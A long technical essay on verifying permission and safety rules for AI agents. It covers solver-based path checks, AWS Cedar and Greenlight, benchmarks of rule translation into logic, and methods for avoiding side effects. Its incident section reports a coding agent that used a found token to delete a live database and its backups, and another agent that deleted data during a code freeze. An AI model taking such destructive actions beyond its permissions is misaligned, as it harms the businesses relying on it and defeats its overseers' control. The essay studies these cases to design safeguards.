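1. The last line needs D or M. D is false, so M must be true.
2. M requires C, and C requires R.
3. The grade must then satisfy *n* ≤ 3, *n* ≤ 2 and *n* ≥ 2. The value 2 works.

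The solver finds that the formula is satisfiable and returns values that satisfy it. In this solution, the agent reads an internal file and copies it into the folder, and the newsletter program then mails it out. A reviewer can confirm this route by following it through the rules.

The company could fix this by letting the newsletter program send only files up to grade 1. The third line becomes M ⇒ C ∧ *n* ≤ 1, which contradicts *n* ≥ 2. Because D is still false, no other set of true-or-false choices works, and the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable.

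### What "no path found" proves

If the formula is unsatisfiable, no combination of values leads to the forbidden outcome. The toy example has only 64 combinations (four grades and four yes-or-no facts), so a program could try them all. Real rules involve amounts, addresses and text, and have far too many combinations to try. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives this as a reason for adding a Z3-based checker to its Common Expression Language, in which developers write such rules. AI agents now write some of these rules, and Google warns that their rules may pass the existing tests but fail in production.

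A proof about routes also has to cover routes of every length. If a file can be in *k* places and the permitted moves never change, a shortest route visits no place twice, so it has at most *k* − 1 moves. With 50 places, checking routes of up to 49 moves is enough. If permission for a move depends on what happened earlier, the checker has to count each combination of place and remembered facts separately, and the limit grows quickly.

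As with any check against a model, a file might still leave by a route that nobody modelled, such as a second connection for the newsletter program. A prover can stay sound by withholding approval whenever the rules contain a feature it doesn't model, but this doesn't protect against false data. If someone mistakenly grades a customer's medical record 1, the corrected rules allow the newsletter program to mail it.

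A solver can also run out of time and return "unknown", which means it has neither found a path nor proved that none exists.

### How reasonable rules combine into a forbidden outcome

Each rule in the example has a good reason behind it. The agent needs personal data to answer customers, and colleagues keep internal files in the folder. The newsletter's editor thought the folder held only material for publication. The third rule would have been harmless if that were true, but the second rule lets other material into the folder.

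People usually review a permission by considering one program and one resource, but a forbidden outcome may depend on a chain of several permissions, often written by different people at different times. With 60 permissions, there are 1,770 pairs and 34,220 groups of three. *Policy Prover* mentions a simple case in which one rule makes a whole area read-only and another makes part of it writable. Someone reading either rule alone would see nothing wrong.

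### AWS's rules for agents

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a similar system for agents that call tools. A gateway sits between the agent and its tools, and administrators write its rules in a language called Cedar. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the gateway blocks every call by default. "Permit" rules allow particular calls, and "forbid" rules override "permit" rules. AWS puts these controls outside the agent because, it argues, a language model can be told to respect access limits but can't reliably enforce them.

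Cedar has no loops and its rules keep no memory of earlier calls, so a program can translate them into formulas fairly easily. AWS checks the formulas when an administrator writes the rules or attaches them to a gateway. Its examples include three mistakes:

- A rule permits refunds if the customer's tier is gold *and* platinum. No customer has both, so the rule never permits anything. The author meant "or".
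- A rule permits a bulk discount if the order is for at least 100 items or for fewer than 100, which covers every order.
- One rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers. Another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers, so the first has no effect.

To find the third mistake, a solver can look for a request that the first rule permits and the second doesn't forbid. Let *a* be the amount of a refund to a gold customer. The request would need *a* < 100 and *a* ≥ 500, which is impossible.

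The same technique can compare two versions of a rule. In another of AWS's examples, the old version permits bulk discounts on orders of 50 or more items, except for limited editions. The new version excludes limited-edition orders only if they are for more than 200 items. The added condition loosens the rule, because the old version blocked all limited-edition orders and the new one permits those of 50 to 200 items, such as an order for 73. A search for orders that only the old version permits finds nothing, so the new version is strictly more permissive.

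These proofs cover how the rules treat every possible request, but only one request at a time. For example, a rule that limits each refund to $500 doesn't limit the total amount refunded.

AWS Greenlight, released in preview on 1 December 2026, also looks at series of calls. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Greenlight denies access to tools and network destinations by default, flags conflicting rules and identifies paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before a team accepts a proposed rule, Greenlight also shows which scenarios and past calls the rule would block. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports AWS's claim that the search covers combinations of permissions that could allow an unintended action.

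In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article, the analyst Frank Dickson says Greenlight adds to the Cedar rules a solver that works through every order in which the agent could call its tools, and rules that can depend on what has already happened in the task.

All three systems combine proofs about the rules with checks on single calls:

| System | Proofs about the rules | Checks on single calls |
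|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | Whether the modelled permissions stay within the operator's boundary | The supervisor allows or blocks each outbound request |
| Cedar rules in AgentCore | Whether a rule permits nothing, permits everything or conflicts with another, and whether a new version permits more | The gateway allows or blocks each tool call |
| Greenlight | Whether rules conflict, and whether the agent could reach something outside its approved access | A gateway or sandbox blocks each call that breaks a rule |

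Each kind of check depends on the other. In the newsletter example, a monitor that checked each call separately would have allowed every step, because no step broke a rule. The proof finds the route to the forbidden outcome, but its conclusion applies to the running agent only if the gateway enforces the rules on every call.

### How far the guarantee extends

AWS chief executive Matt Garman said Greenlight's logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*). An AWS director told Millward that the service gives "100 percent enforcement" instead of 99.9%.

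The enforcement claim is plausible for calls that pass through the gateway, because the gateway evaluates a fixed formula and doesn't rely on a language model's judgement. The claim about misinterpretation goes too far, because the formula may not express what the company meant, even if the solver interprets it exactly.

*AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) attributes another doubtful claim to AWS, that a rule shown to hold in one scenario can be trusted in all of them. A rule that holds in one scenario has only passed a test. AWS doesn't have to test each scenario separately because a proof covers every scenario in the model at once.

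Dickson credits AWS's documentation with listing the assumptions behind each result. The analysis assumes the tools' reports are true, so it can't detect an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover other spellings. The permission check covers only the gateway the user names, so the agent might still be able to reach another. For some questions, the analysis is inconclusive.

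### Permitted actions that do harm

Garman argued for Greenlight by calculating that an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of its steps has about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without one. (The exact figure is 36.8% if the errors are independent.) But permission rules can stop only the errors that break a rule, and an agent that refunds $80 on the wrong order may break none. Even when a rule catches an error, blocking the call doesn't finish the task, as the experiments with customer-service agents showed.

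AWS's own discount example has this limit. The customer's tier comes from a signed token that the language model can't alter, but the model supplies the order quantity. The gateway can require a quantity of at least 50, but it can't determine from the call whether the customer ordered 60 items or the model made a mistake.

Stricter rules prevent more harm but also block more useful work. An operator could protect the storage agent's data by forbidding all deletion, but the agent could then never clear a volume. Conditional permissions are less restrictive. Suppose the agent may delete the volume only when a backup is stored elsewhere (K ∧ ¬V), and may delete the backup only while the live data exists (L). Neither deletion can remove the last copy. The backward reachable set shrinks from all eight states to the two forbidden ones, so the agent can follow any plan the rules permit without losing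 all the data.

The guarantee still fails if the storage tool reports a backup that doesn't exist.

Unlike a plan check, the proof doesn't need to be repeated for each task. It stays valid until someone changes the rules, the tools or the boundary, and it doesn't depend on the agent's intentions. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst quoted by CBINEWS, says the gateway can still block a forbidden action that a misleading instruction has led the agent to try, as long as every relevant action goes through the gateway.

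AWS has used automated reasoning for more than a decade. One of its tools checks whether a storage area is open to the internet through any possible access path, which is a question with a precise answer. A person still has to interpret a rule such as "use good judgement with upset customers", one of Bellamkonda's examples.

There is little evidence yet of how well Greenlight works for agents. Delta Air Lines plans to use it to verify that agents follow the airline's rules, and the mortgage-technology company LoanLogics wants to check its agents against thousands of lenders' rules. Dickson cautions that such commitments aren't proven results in production. He advises companies to run new rules in a logging mode first, to see what they would have blocked, and, until they trust the rules, to keep a person involved in any action that can't be undone.

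## Translating written rules into formal conditions

A proof about an airline's cancellation rule is a proof about the formula that represents the rule, so it protects the airline only if the formula matches what the rule's writers meant. A formula is *syntactically* correct if it follows the grammar of its language, so that a program can read it. It is *semantically* correct if it allows exactly what the writers meant to allow. A program can check the grammar almost instantly, but it can't check the meaning from the formula alone, because the formula doesn't contain the writers' intention.

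### Three versions of one rule

Take the rule "Check whether any flight has been flown before cancelling a reservation" again. The method from the first section adds a fact to the state that records the relevant past, and forbids cancelling while that fact is false. There are at least three plausible choices for what the fact should record:

- A: the agent has made a check.
- B: the agent has made a check on this reservation.
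- S: a check on this reservation has come back clear, meaning that no flight has been flown.

With C for "the agent has cancelled the reservation", the forbidden sets are C ∧ ¬A, C ∧ ¬B and C ∧ ¬S. All three are valid formulas, and regressing them through *cancel* gives ¬A, ¬B and ¬S. They give different verdicts on plans for cancelling reservation RES123:

| Plan | Using A | Using B | Using S |
|---|---|---|---|
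| Cancel RES123 | fails | fails | fails |
| Check RES456, then cancel RES123 | passes | fails | fails |
| Check RES123, then cancel whatever the result | passes | passes | fails |
| Check RES123, cancel if clear, otherwise refuse | passes | passes | passes |

Suppose the customer has already flown the outward leg, and the agent plans to check RES123 and then cancel it regardless of what the check shows. This plan breaks the rule as anyone at the airline would understand it, yet a verifier using A or B would prove the plan correct. B is arguably the literal meaning of the English sentence, which only mentions checking. He and colleagues chose S for Soteria.

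Even S accepts an old check, although a flight may have departed since then. A stricter condition could require the check to be the last call before the cancellation, but it would reject a harmless plan that checks the flights, works out the age of the booking and then cancels.

A condition that is too weak lets violations pass, and one that is too strong makes the checker reject good plans. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, point out that a formula can be safe without matching the intention exactly, as long as any error is in the right direction. A rule that the checker enforces may be too strong but not too weak. A statement that the checker relies on, such as a tool's contract, may be too weak, but it must not guarantee more than the tool delivers.

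### When a proof is worse than no proof

Suppose an agent checks the right reservation but ignores the result in 20 of every 1,000 cancellations, and staff who review each cancellation catch 18 of these errors. The company then installs a verifier that uses B, and it proves every plan correct. The proofs are valid, but the company stops the reviews because of them, so all 20 wrong cancellations go through instead of 2.

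A runtime monitor won't catch a mistranslated rule if it tests the same formula as the verifier. Soteria's monitor and verifier, for example, share one set of rules, so a mistake in a rule affects both. A proof that relies on the mistaken rule can still succeed, and unlike a failed test, it gives no one a reason to investigate. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls this the false-assurance problem.

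If the company had kept its reviews, the verifier would have helped, since B still blocks cancellations made without any check. How much a company can relax its other safeguards therefore depends on both the proof and how well it has validated the translation. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), which describes a workflow for translating programs and their documentation into a verifier's language, warns against treating the result as end-to-end verification, partly because nobody has formally established that all the translations are correct.

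### How well language models translate planning problems

Writing formulas takes expertise, so companies increasingly have language models write the first draft. The best-known evidence on the models' accuracy is now old. In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) asked models to write a planning problem's starting state and goal in PDDL, the standard planning language, from an English description. The problems came from three simple domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.

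Two PDDL files can look different but describe the same problem, so Zuo and colleagues wrote a program to check whether two files are equivalent. It adds to each goal every fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached, then looks for a way to match the objects in one file to those in the other that makes the two problems identical.

GPT-4o's output was syntactically valid in 96.1% of cases, and a planner could solve 94.4% of its problems, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best model fine-tuned for the task, a version of Gemma 2, reached 34.2%. A planner can solve a mistranslated problem, so a working plan is poor evidence that the translation is right. Many of the errors came from adding object types to domains that don't use them, rather than from misreading the English, probably because published examples often include them.

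*Toward Safe LLM Agents* still uses these figures to argue that specification is the bottleneck in making agents safe. More recent models do far better on this benchmark. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested three models on about 60 of its problems. Each model could revise its answer up to twice, using error messages from a parser, a planner and another language model acting as a critic. Without any worked examples in the prompt, the share with the right meaning was:

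| Model | First attempt | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 96.7% | 100% |

Even a perfect score on 60 problems is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%. The descriptions also closely follow the structure of the PDDL files, which company rules rarely do.

Rosa and colleagues also tried problems involving numbers and durations. Nearly all of GPT-5.5's and Opus 4.7's files passed the automatic checks, but at most 13% of GPT-5.5's and 25% of Opus 4.7's matched the reference file. Matching is a much stricter test, because a file that states the same problem in another way counts as different. Neither the checks nor the match rates establish whether the files had the right meaning.

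The critic was not a reliable substitute for a person. When Rosa and colleagues reviewed 24 outputs by hand, they agreed with the critic on 13. Three of the 12 translations it had accepted were unfaithful to the description, and eight of the 12 it had rejected were faithful. The main experiments used GPT-4.1-mini as the critic, so a stronger model might do better.

### Translating safety rules

Planetarium covers starting states and goals, but not prohibitions. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could translate safety rules for household robots into temporal logic. For each rule, a program converted the model's formula and a reference formula into automata and checked whether both accepted exactly the same behaviour.

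Some rules forbid a state, such as having kitchen paper near the oven while the oven is on. Others restrict the order of events, for example by requiring that an oven be turned off at some point after it is turned on.

| Model | Syntax errors | Right meaning, all rules | Right meaning, forbidden states | Right meaning, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 51.4% | 36.7% | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1% | 82.1% | 74.4% | 96.8% |
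| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% | 66.0% | 50.2% | 95.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.0% | 84.5% | 78.9% | 94.9% |

All four models did worst on rules about forbidden states, which matter most for backward checking because they define the forbidden set directly. This is surprising because these rules look simpler. GPT-5's score on rules about order shows that it had no trouble with the notation, so it may have chosen different objects or conditions from those in the reference formulas. The scores don't show whether the mismatched formulas were too weak, too strong or reasonable alternatives.

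Zhan and colleagues also tested whether the models obeyed the rules when planning. With no rules in the prompt, 83.4% of DeepSeek's plans were safe. This rose to 94.2% with the rules in English and 96.5% with them in temporal logic. For GPT-5, the figures were 68.0%, 71.8% and 73.9%. Stating the rules formally therefore helped slightly more than stating them in English, but some plans were still unsafe either way.

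A high-level plan can show whether the robot turns off the oven, but not how close to the oven it puts the kitchen paper. Even a correct formula about distance is of little use if the checker's state doesn't include distance. When Zhan and colleagues ran agents in a more detailed physical simulation, with rules about properties such as distance, at most 15.4% of any model's runs were safe, even with the formulas in the prompt. Unsafe coordinates from the language model and the robot's low-level controls both contributed to the unsafe runs.

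Part of the difficulty may come from the test questions. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which also translates English into temporal logic, reports ambiguities and inconsistencies in existing benchmarks and removes 48.43% of their data. Its method scored 96.4% and 100% on the two most strictly filtered datasets. But a company can't discard its rules because they are ambiguous. In the paper's work on driving laws, the main obstacle was a gap in the vocabulary of basic facts from which the formulas are built.

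### What AWS's 99% measures

AWS sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which translates a company's rules into logic and then tests whether a chatbot's answers follow from them. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, report that it exceeds 99% "soundness", which is not a measure of how accurately it translates the rules.

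The test had 563 question-and-answer pairs about written rules. The service judged each pair three times, and nobody had corrected its translation of the rules.

| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 169 | 962 |
| Answers that were wrong, incomplete or impossible to verify | 10 | 548 |

An and colleagues define soundness as the share of *all* decisions that are not wrong approvals. Their service made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, so its soundness was 99.4%. A service that never approved anything would score 100%, and the researchers acknowledge that the measure rewards abstaining. They therefore also report that the service approved only 14.9% of the valid answers. Of the answers it approved, 94.4% were valid, so roughly one approval in 18 was wrong.

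They defend this trade-off for regulated businesses, where telling a customer something false does more harm than passing a question to staff. An operator can use the 99.4% to judge how rarely the service will approve a wrong answer from the chatbot. The figure doesn't show how often the service translates a rule correctly, because it combines errors in the rules with errors in translating the answer. It is also weaker than soundness in a plan check, which allows no wrong approvals.

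### Comparing several translations

One way to find translation errors is to have several models translate the same text independently and use a solver to check whether the results are equivalent. AWS's service does this for the answers it checks. Requiring three translations to agree reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but also reduced correct approvals from 317 to 169.

Comparing the models' translations catches random errors and exposes sentences that models translate differently, but it misses any error the models share. If seven of ten models translate the airline rule literally as B and three translate it as S, a majority vote selects the wrong version. Acar and Goldweber compared ways of choosing among candidate formulas on 20 security rules for AWS's cloud. Experts judged the majority's choice unsafe to enforce for five of the rules.

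Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, use a different comparison. A language model translates a rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. A formal tool checks whether the two formulas agree. If they don't, the method identifies the faulty step and tries to repair it. Agreement is weaker evidence when the error is in the first step. If that step turns the airline rule into A, an accurate English version would read "make some check before cancelling", and translating that into logic would produce A again. But the airline's staff could spot the missing words in the English version without reading any logic.

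### Asking what the author meant

A solver can find the sessions where B and S give different results, but it can't decide which version is right. Every session that satisfies S also satisfies B, so they differ only when B ∧ ¬S holds, meaning that the agent checked this reservation, no check came back clear, and it cancelled anyway. Someone who knows the airline can immediately say whether that is acceptable.

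Acar and Goldweber build their method on questions like this. They arrange the candidate formulas by strength, start with the strongest ones that are safe to enforce, and move to a weaker one only if the extra cases it allows are acceptable too. For the airline rule, someone using the method would start at S, ask whether the cases in B ∧ ¬S are acceptable, and stay at S when told "no".

In their system, a language model answers the questions. A wrong "no" leaves the rule stricter than necessary, while a wrong "yes" can let violations through. The method chose a safe formula in all 20 cases. When the same model had to judge each whole formula separately, it made an unsafe choice in five cases and rejected every candidate in another six. The method therefore seems to have worked because it asked about small differences. On 152 further statements, however, it made at least three unsafe choices.

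Sometimes the candidates leave cases that the model can't classify. The method then produces a formula describing exactly those cases, which shows what to ask the rule's author. Suppose one candidate accepts a clear check from any earlier conversation and another requires a check in the present one. The unresolved cases are those where the only clear check came from an earlier conversation, and the airline has to decide whether that is enough.

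Real documents contain many such gaps. An and colleagues spent several person-hours correcting a translation of Ryanair's refund rules. One sentence in the rules offered a refund if departure was delayed by at least five hours, but didn't make clear whether a passenger who took the delayed flight could also claim. Another left it unclear what happens if someone dies on the day of travel rather than before it. On 62 test questions, the corrections reduced wrong approvals from two to none and raised the share of valid answers approved from 25% to 45.5%. These results may somewhat overstate the improvement, because about two thirds of the questions were used in making the corrections.

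### Test cases and conditions that nothing can break

A test case for a rule is a short scenario with an expected verdict. For example, "the agent checks RES123, finds a flown flight and cancels" should fail. Running this scenario reveals the error in B, which allows it. The scenario "the agent checks RES456, finds no flown flights and cancels RES123" should also fail. It reveals the error in A, which allows it, but not the error in B.

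People tend to test the cases they already have in mind, so AWS's service can also use a solver to generate scenarios from the formal rules. Each scenario comes with the verdict the rules imply, and a person only has to say whether it is right. *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers* automates more of the work by having a language model write concrete examples, which a solver then uses to check the translation. However, a model that has misunderstood a rule may write examples with the same misunderstanding.

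A solver can also check for rules that block nothing or everything, much as AWS's does for permission rules. A rule blocks nothing if no session can break it. This could happen if the airline renamed its cancellation tool and the formula still used the old name. Then no call would match, and every plan would pass. If every session that includes a cancellation breaks the rule, it forbids all cancellations. A, B and S pass both tests, so the tests can't identify the right version.

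Contradictions need similar checks. If two enforced rules contradict each other, every plan fails, and someone will soon notice. The error is harder to spot when two assumptions contradict each other, because the solver can then prove anything and every plan passes. Soteria's progress check guards against this by testing whether each stage of a plan is reachable.

In the Ryanair document, a general sentence denied refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and a later section made an exception for passengers denied boarding. The translation turned both into rules without exceptions. Together, the rules made it logically impossible for a passenger to be denied boarding on a flight that operated, and the service flagged a question about that case. AWS's user guide *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* warns about a related error, in which the translation produces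 a bare statement such as "eligible for parental leave", which is then true of everyone, instead of a rule with conditions.

### Going through the document clause by clause

The methods so far start from a formula, so none of them reliably finds a rule that the translator left out. To find missing rules, someone has to start from the document. He et al. went through each benchmark's rules clause by clause. For every rule about changing data that could be enforced from the log of tool calls, they checked that at least one formula covered it.

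AWS automates part of this with a report that links each formal rule to the sentences it came from. If a sentence has no rules linked to it, the translation may have missed it. The user guide suggests showing the report to the people who wrote the document, since they can compare it with what they meant without reading the formal logic.

A formula can cover a rule but be too weak to enforce it. For example, one of Soteria's airline formulas covers the rule that a refund must come from the reservation. It requires the refund amount to *depend on* data from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. A refund of twice the fare also depends on that data, so this formula would allow it, although another rule might not. A reviewer who only checks that every clause is covered would miss the problem, but a test case with a doubled refund would reveal it.

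Writing Soteria's rules took He and colleagues a few hours for each of the three benchmarks, mostly spent reading the documents and checking the language model's drafts. They ended up with 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for the retailer and 41 for the file and document tasks. That is little work for rules that apply to every later task, though a real company's rulebook may be much longer than a benchmark's.

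He and colleagues didn't catch every error in those few hours, since they corrected some rules during their audit, after agents had already run under the earlier versions. A company could run a similar audit by having people compare a sample of completed sessions, including those that broke no formal rule, with the original document. If an agent cancelled a flown reservation under B, the log would contain no violation, but a person reading the session would see that the check had found a flown flight.

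## Harmful outcomes that nobody listed

Comparing formulas with a company's document can't reveal a harm that the document doesn't mention. On 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent deleted the database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider Railway.

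### What happened at PocketOS

PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the deletion in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the company's systems, when it ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It needed an API token, a digital key that lets a program use a service, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes, and the agent used it to delete one in nine seconds.

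The volume held live customer data, and Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. The next morning, when people arrived to collect cars, the rental firms had no record of their bookings.

By Sunday, Crane had announced that the data was back. Railway's chief executive said his team restored it within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, according to one of its engineers (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

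When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Its answer is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation without access to what produced its earlier action.

### The check that would have caught it

The storage agent's checker rejects a deletion if no backup exists or the backup is on the volume (¬K ∨ V). At PocketOS the backups were on the volume, so a checker with the same forbidden set and an accurate value for V would have rejected the call.

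A checker that left V out and assumed that backups survive a deletion would have approved it. Railway's documentation page *Backups* included the missing fact in a list of caveats: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups."

At least one customer had already seen the danger. In the Railway forum thread *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny worried about accidentally wiping the live volume while clearing test volumes, and losing its backups too. Another user suggested keeping a backup elsewhere. People had good reason to record that wiping a volume also deletes its backups, but they recorded it where no program would use it to check a deletion.

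If K counts every copy that anyone holds, PocketOS never entered the forbidden set, because Railway still had offsite copies of the data. But the rental firms lost a weekend of normal business. A rule against taking the live database offline (¬L) would have covered that harm without requiring any facts about backups. The checker would still have to use the provider's records, instead of the agent's guess, to determine whether the volume held live data.

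Nobody had much reason to write such a rule for this task, which was about credentials in a test system. The safety rule that the agent quoted afterwards prohibited destructive git commands, which alter a project's code history. Deleting a volume isn't a git command, so an agent could follow that rule and still delete the database.

Listing a harmful outcome doesn't prevent it unless something enforces the list. Fortune (2025) reported in July that an agent made by Replit had deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes.

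### Three ways a specification can be incomplete

Suppose the storage agent follows the plan that passed in the first section: make a backup, move it off the volume, and delete the volume. This time, it moves the backup to a public web server. K is true and V is false at the end, so the plan still passes. The forbidden set covers losing the customers' data but not exposing it, and anyone can now download that data.

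The checker may miss a harmful outcome because somebody left it off the list. For example, the world model may contain a fact E, "outsiders can get a copy", that the forbidden set doesn't include. Forbidding (¬L ∧ ¬K) ∨ E fixes this. Regressing E through a move to a public server gives "true", so the checker then rejects that move in every state.

Or the model may not contain E at all. It then represents a private server and a public one as the same place, "off the volume", so no formula in its vocabulary can forbid one without forbidding the other. The only safe choice would be to forbid moving backups anywhere. The SC Media UK headline *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* suggests a similar gap. A junction is a folder that points to another folder, so a program that doesn't account for junctions can delete files far from where it appears to be working.

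Harm can also build up from steps that are each acceptable. Suppose a rule forbids an agent from deleting the last backup. The agent has 30 daily backups and deletes 29 of them, one at a time, to save space. Every deletion leaves at least one backup, so none breaks the rule. But if only last night's backup remains and an error corrupted the data two days ago, the company has no good copy. This outcome could be listed as an ordinary forbidden set if the state included the number of backups and any number below seven were forbidden. But someone has to realise that the total matters, and they are unlikely to if they review each deletion separately.

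*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, by Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, describes why people write incomplete goals. They may not realise that a side effect is possible, misunderstand what a fact in the model refers to, or not know which facts the model contains. Some expect the program to use common sense to fill the gaps, as a human assistant would. In other cases the model is at fault, because it may have no term for the side effect or may wrongly treat it as impossible.

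Klassen and colleagues expect learned models to make several of these mistakes more common. People who build a planning model by hand usually write the goal at the same time, so they know the model's vocabulary and have thought about how its actions work. Someone who uses a learned model may understand neither. But a learned model may describe far more of the world than a handmade one, which could let a program detect changes that its user never thought to mention.

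An agent can notice a change without recognising it as harmful. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of a robot that observes a scratch it has made on a wall but has no information that scratches are undesirable. The paper adds that such effects are hard to identify at design time because they often don't stop the agent from finishing its task.

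### Asking the user which changes are acceptable

An agent could treat every change as forbidden until someone permits it, and ask about the changes that would help most. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, divide the features of the world into those the agent may change, those it must not change, and those it has no instructions about. The agent leaves this last group alone until it gets an answer.

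In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. The quickest route crosses a carpet and dirties it. Other routes involve moving a box or opening a door. Asking about every object in the building would be tedious, so the program first works out which ones matter:

1. It finds the best route on the assumption that every unknown feature may change. This route crosses the carpet, so the carpet is worth asking about.
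2. It assumes the carpet is off limits and finds the next best route, which moves a box and opens a door. Both join the list.
3. It repeats this for different combinations of the features on the list, until no new ones appear.

In the example, this leaves four objects. The program doesn't need to ask about a third box or another door, because no best route would change them, whatever the user said.

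If the robot may interrupt the user only once, it picks the question with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is how much worse the robot does than if it had asked the best question. For example, the robot might already have a permitted route that takes 10 minutes, while crossing the carpet would take 2 minutes and moving a box would take 5. It can ask about only one of these two options.

- If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is off limits but the box isn't. The robot takes 10 minutes when the other question would have led to a 5-minute route, so its regret is 5.
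- If it asks about the box, the worst case is that the box is off limits but the carpet isn't. The robot takes 10 minutes instead of 2, so its regret is 8.

The robot therefore asks about the carpet. In 1,500 trials on a small grid with ten carpets, the program found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search wherever the two could be compared, and took less time. It beat a simpler method by the widest margin when there were many relevant carpets and the robot could ask about only some of them. Taking shortcuts in the search for a good question doesn't make the robot less safe, because the robot still changes only what it has permission to change.

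Sometimes the agent has no permitted route. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) has the agent ask the user one question at a time until it either finds a safe route or proves that none exists. In one of the paper's examples, two routes share a feature. Suppose both go through a door, then one crosses a carpet and the other moves a box. The user will permit the door with probability 0.5, and the carpet and the box with probability 0.6 each.

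The obvious strategy is to start with a change that the user will probably allow, such as crossing the carpet. This takes 2.24 questions on average. Starting with the door takes 1.7, because a refusal settles the matter at once. One of their methods finds this by scoring each question:

score = P(yes) × share of blocking sets removed + P(no) × share of routes closed

A blocking set is a set of refusals that would together close every route, with none that could be left out. The two blocking sets here are refusing the door and refusing both the carpet and the box. The door scores 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and the carpet scores 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 × ½ = 0.5. In tests with up to 14 carpets, this method and a slightly slower one asked nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy. With 14 carpets, computing the best strategy took about 41 seconds per question.

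This approach suits the PocketOS case well. Nobody had told the agent that it could change any volume, so it would have had to ask first. But if it had asked only "May I delete this staging volume?", Crane might well have said yes. He needed to be told that the volume held live data and the backups. An agent can ask only about features in its model, and Zhang and colleagues assume that the model is complete and that the user understands every feature in it.

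Permissions for single features can also miss dangerous combinations. Suppose the storage agent has to clear a volume that has no backup. Its goal permits it to make L false. Nobody has said whether it may create backups, so it leaves K alone and deletes the volume. The data is lost even though the agent changed nothing without permission. Zhang and colleagues note that a permission could depend on other features, such as "L may become false only if K is true", but this greatly increases the number of cases the program has to consider.

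### Preserving what other people can do

Instead of asking, the agent could look for the plan with the fewest side effects. The simplest measure is the number of facts that the plan changes beyond those in its goal, but the storage agent would make the same mistake using this measure. Deleting the volume without a backup changes only L, which the goal requires. Making a backup first also changes K, so the careful plan has one more side effect than the plan that loses the data.

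Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), count the goals that other people or machines can no longer reach. For each pair of an agent *i* and a goal *g* that *i* could reach before the plan:

score = sum of weights *w*(*g*, *i*) over the pairs where *i* can no longer reach *g* after the plan

A lower score is better. If each weight is the probability that agent *i* acts next and wants *g*, the score is the probability that the plan has ruined the next agent's goal.

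They illustrate this with a truck that leaks oil on every square it crosses on its way to a factory. Animals can't cross oil. A beaver might want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon might want to reach a fountain. With all weights equal to 1, the direct route scores 3 because it blocks all three goals. The truck can also clean as many as three squares. If it cleans the right ones, the beaver can reach the tree and the raccoon can reach the fountain, so the score falls to 1.

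But the raccoon now has to take a different path, and replanning can itself be a burden. Klassen and colleagues therefore define a second score, which counts the existing plans that no longer work. The cleaner route scores 2 because two plans fail: the beaver's plan to reach the wood and the raccoon's original path to the fountain. The researchers turn both scores into action costs, so that a planner that minimises cost will look for the least disruptive plan.

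The method handles the storage agent's choice correctly if the operator may later want to restore the data. Deleting without a backup makes that goal unreachable, while the careful plan preserves it. This works without anyone forbidding data loss by name, but it requires a list of goals, which Klassen and colleagues wrote by hand in their examples. A plan that moves the backup to a public server still lets the operator restore the data, so it scores zero unless the list includes a goal such as "keep the data private". Anyone who thinks of adding that goal could just as well have added data exposure to the forbidden set.

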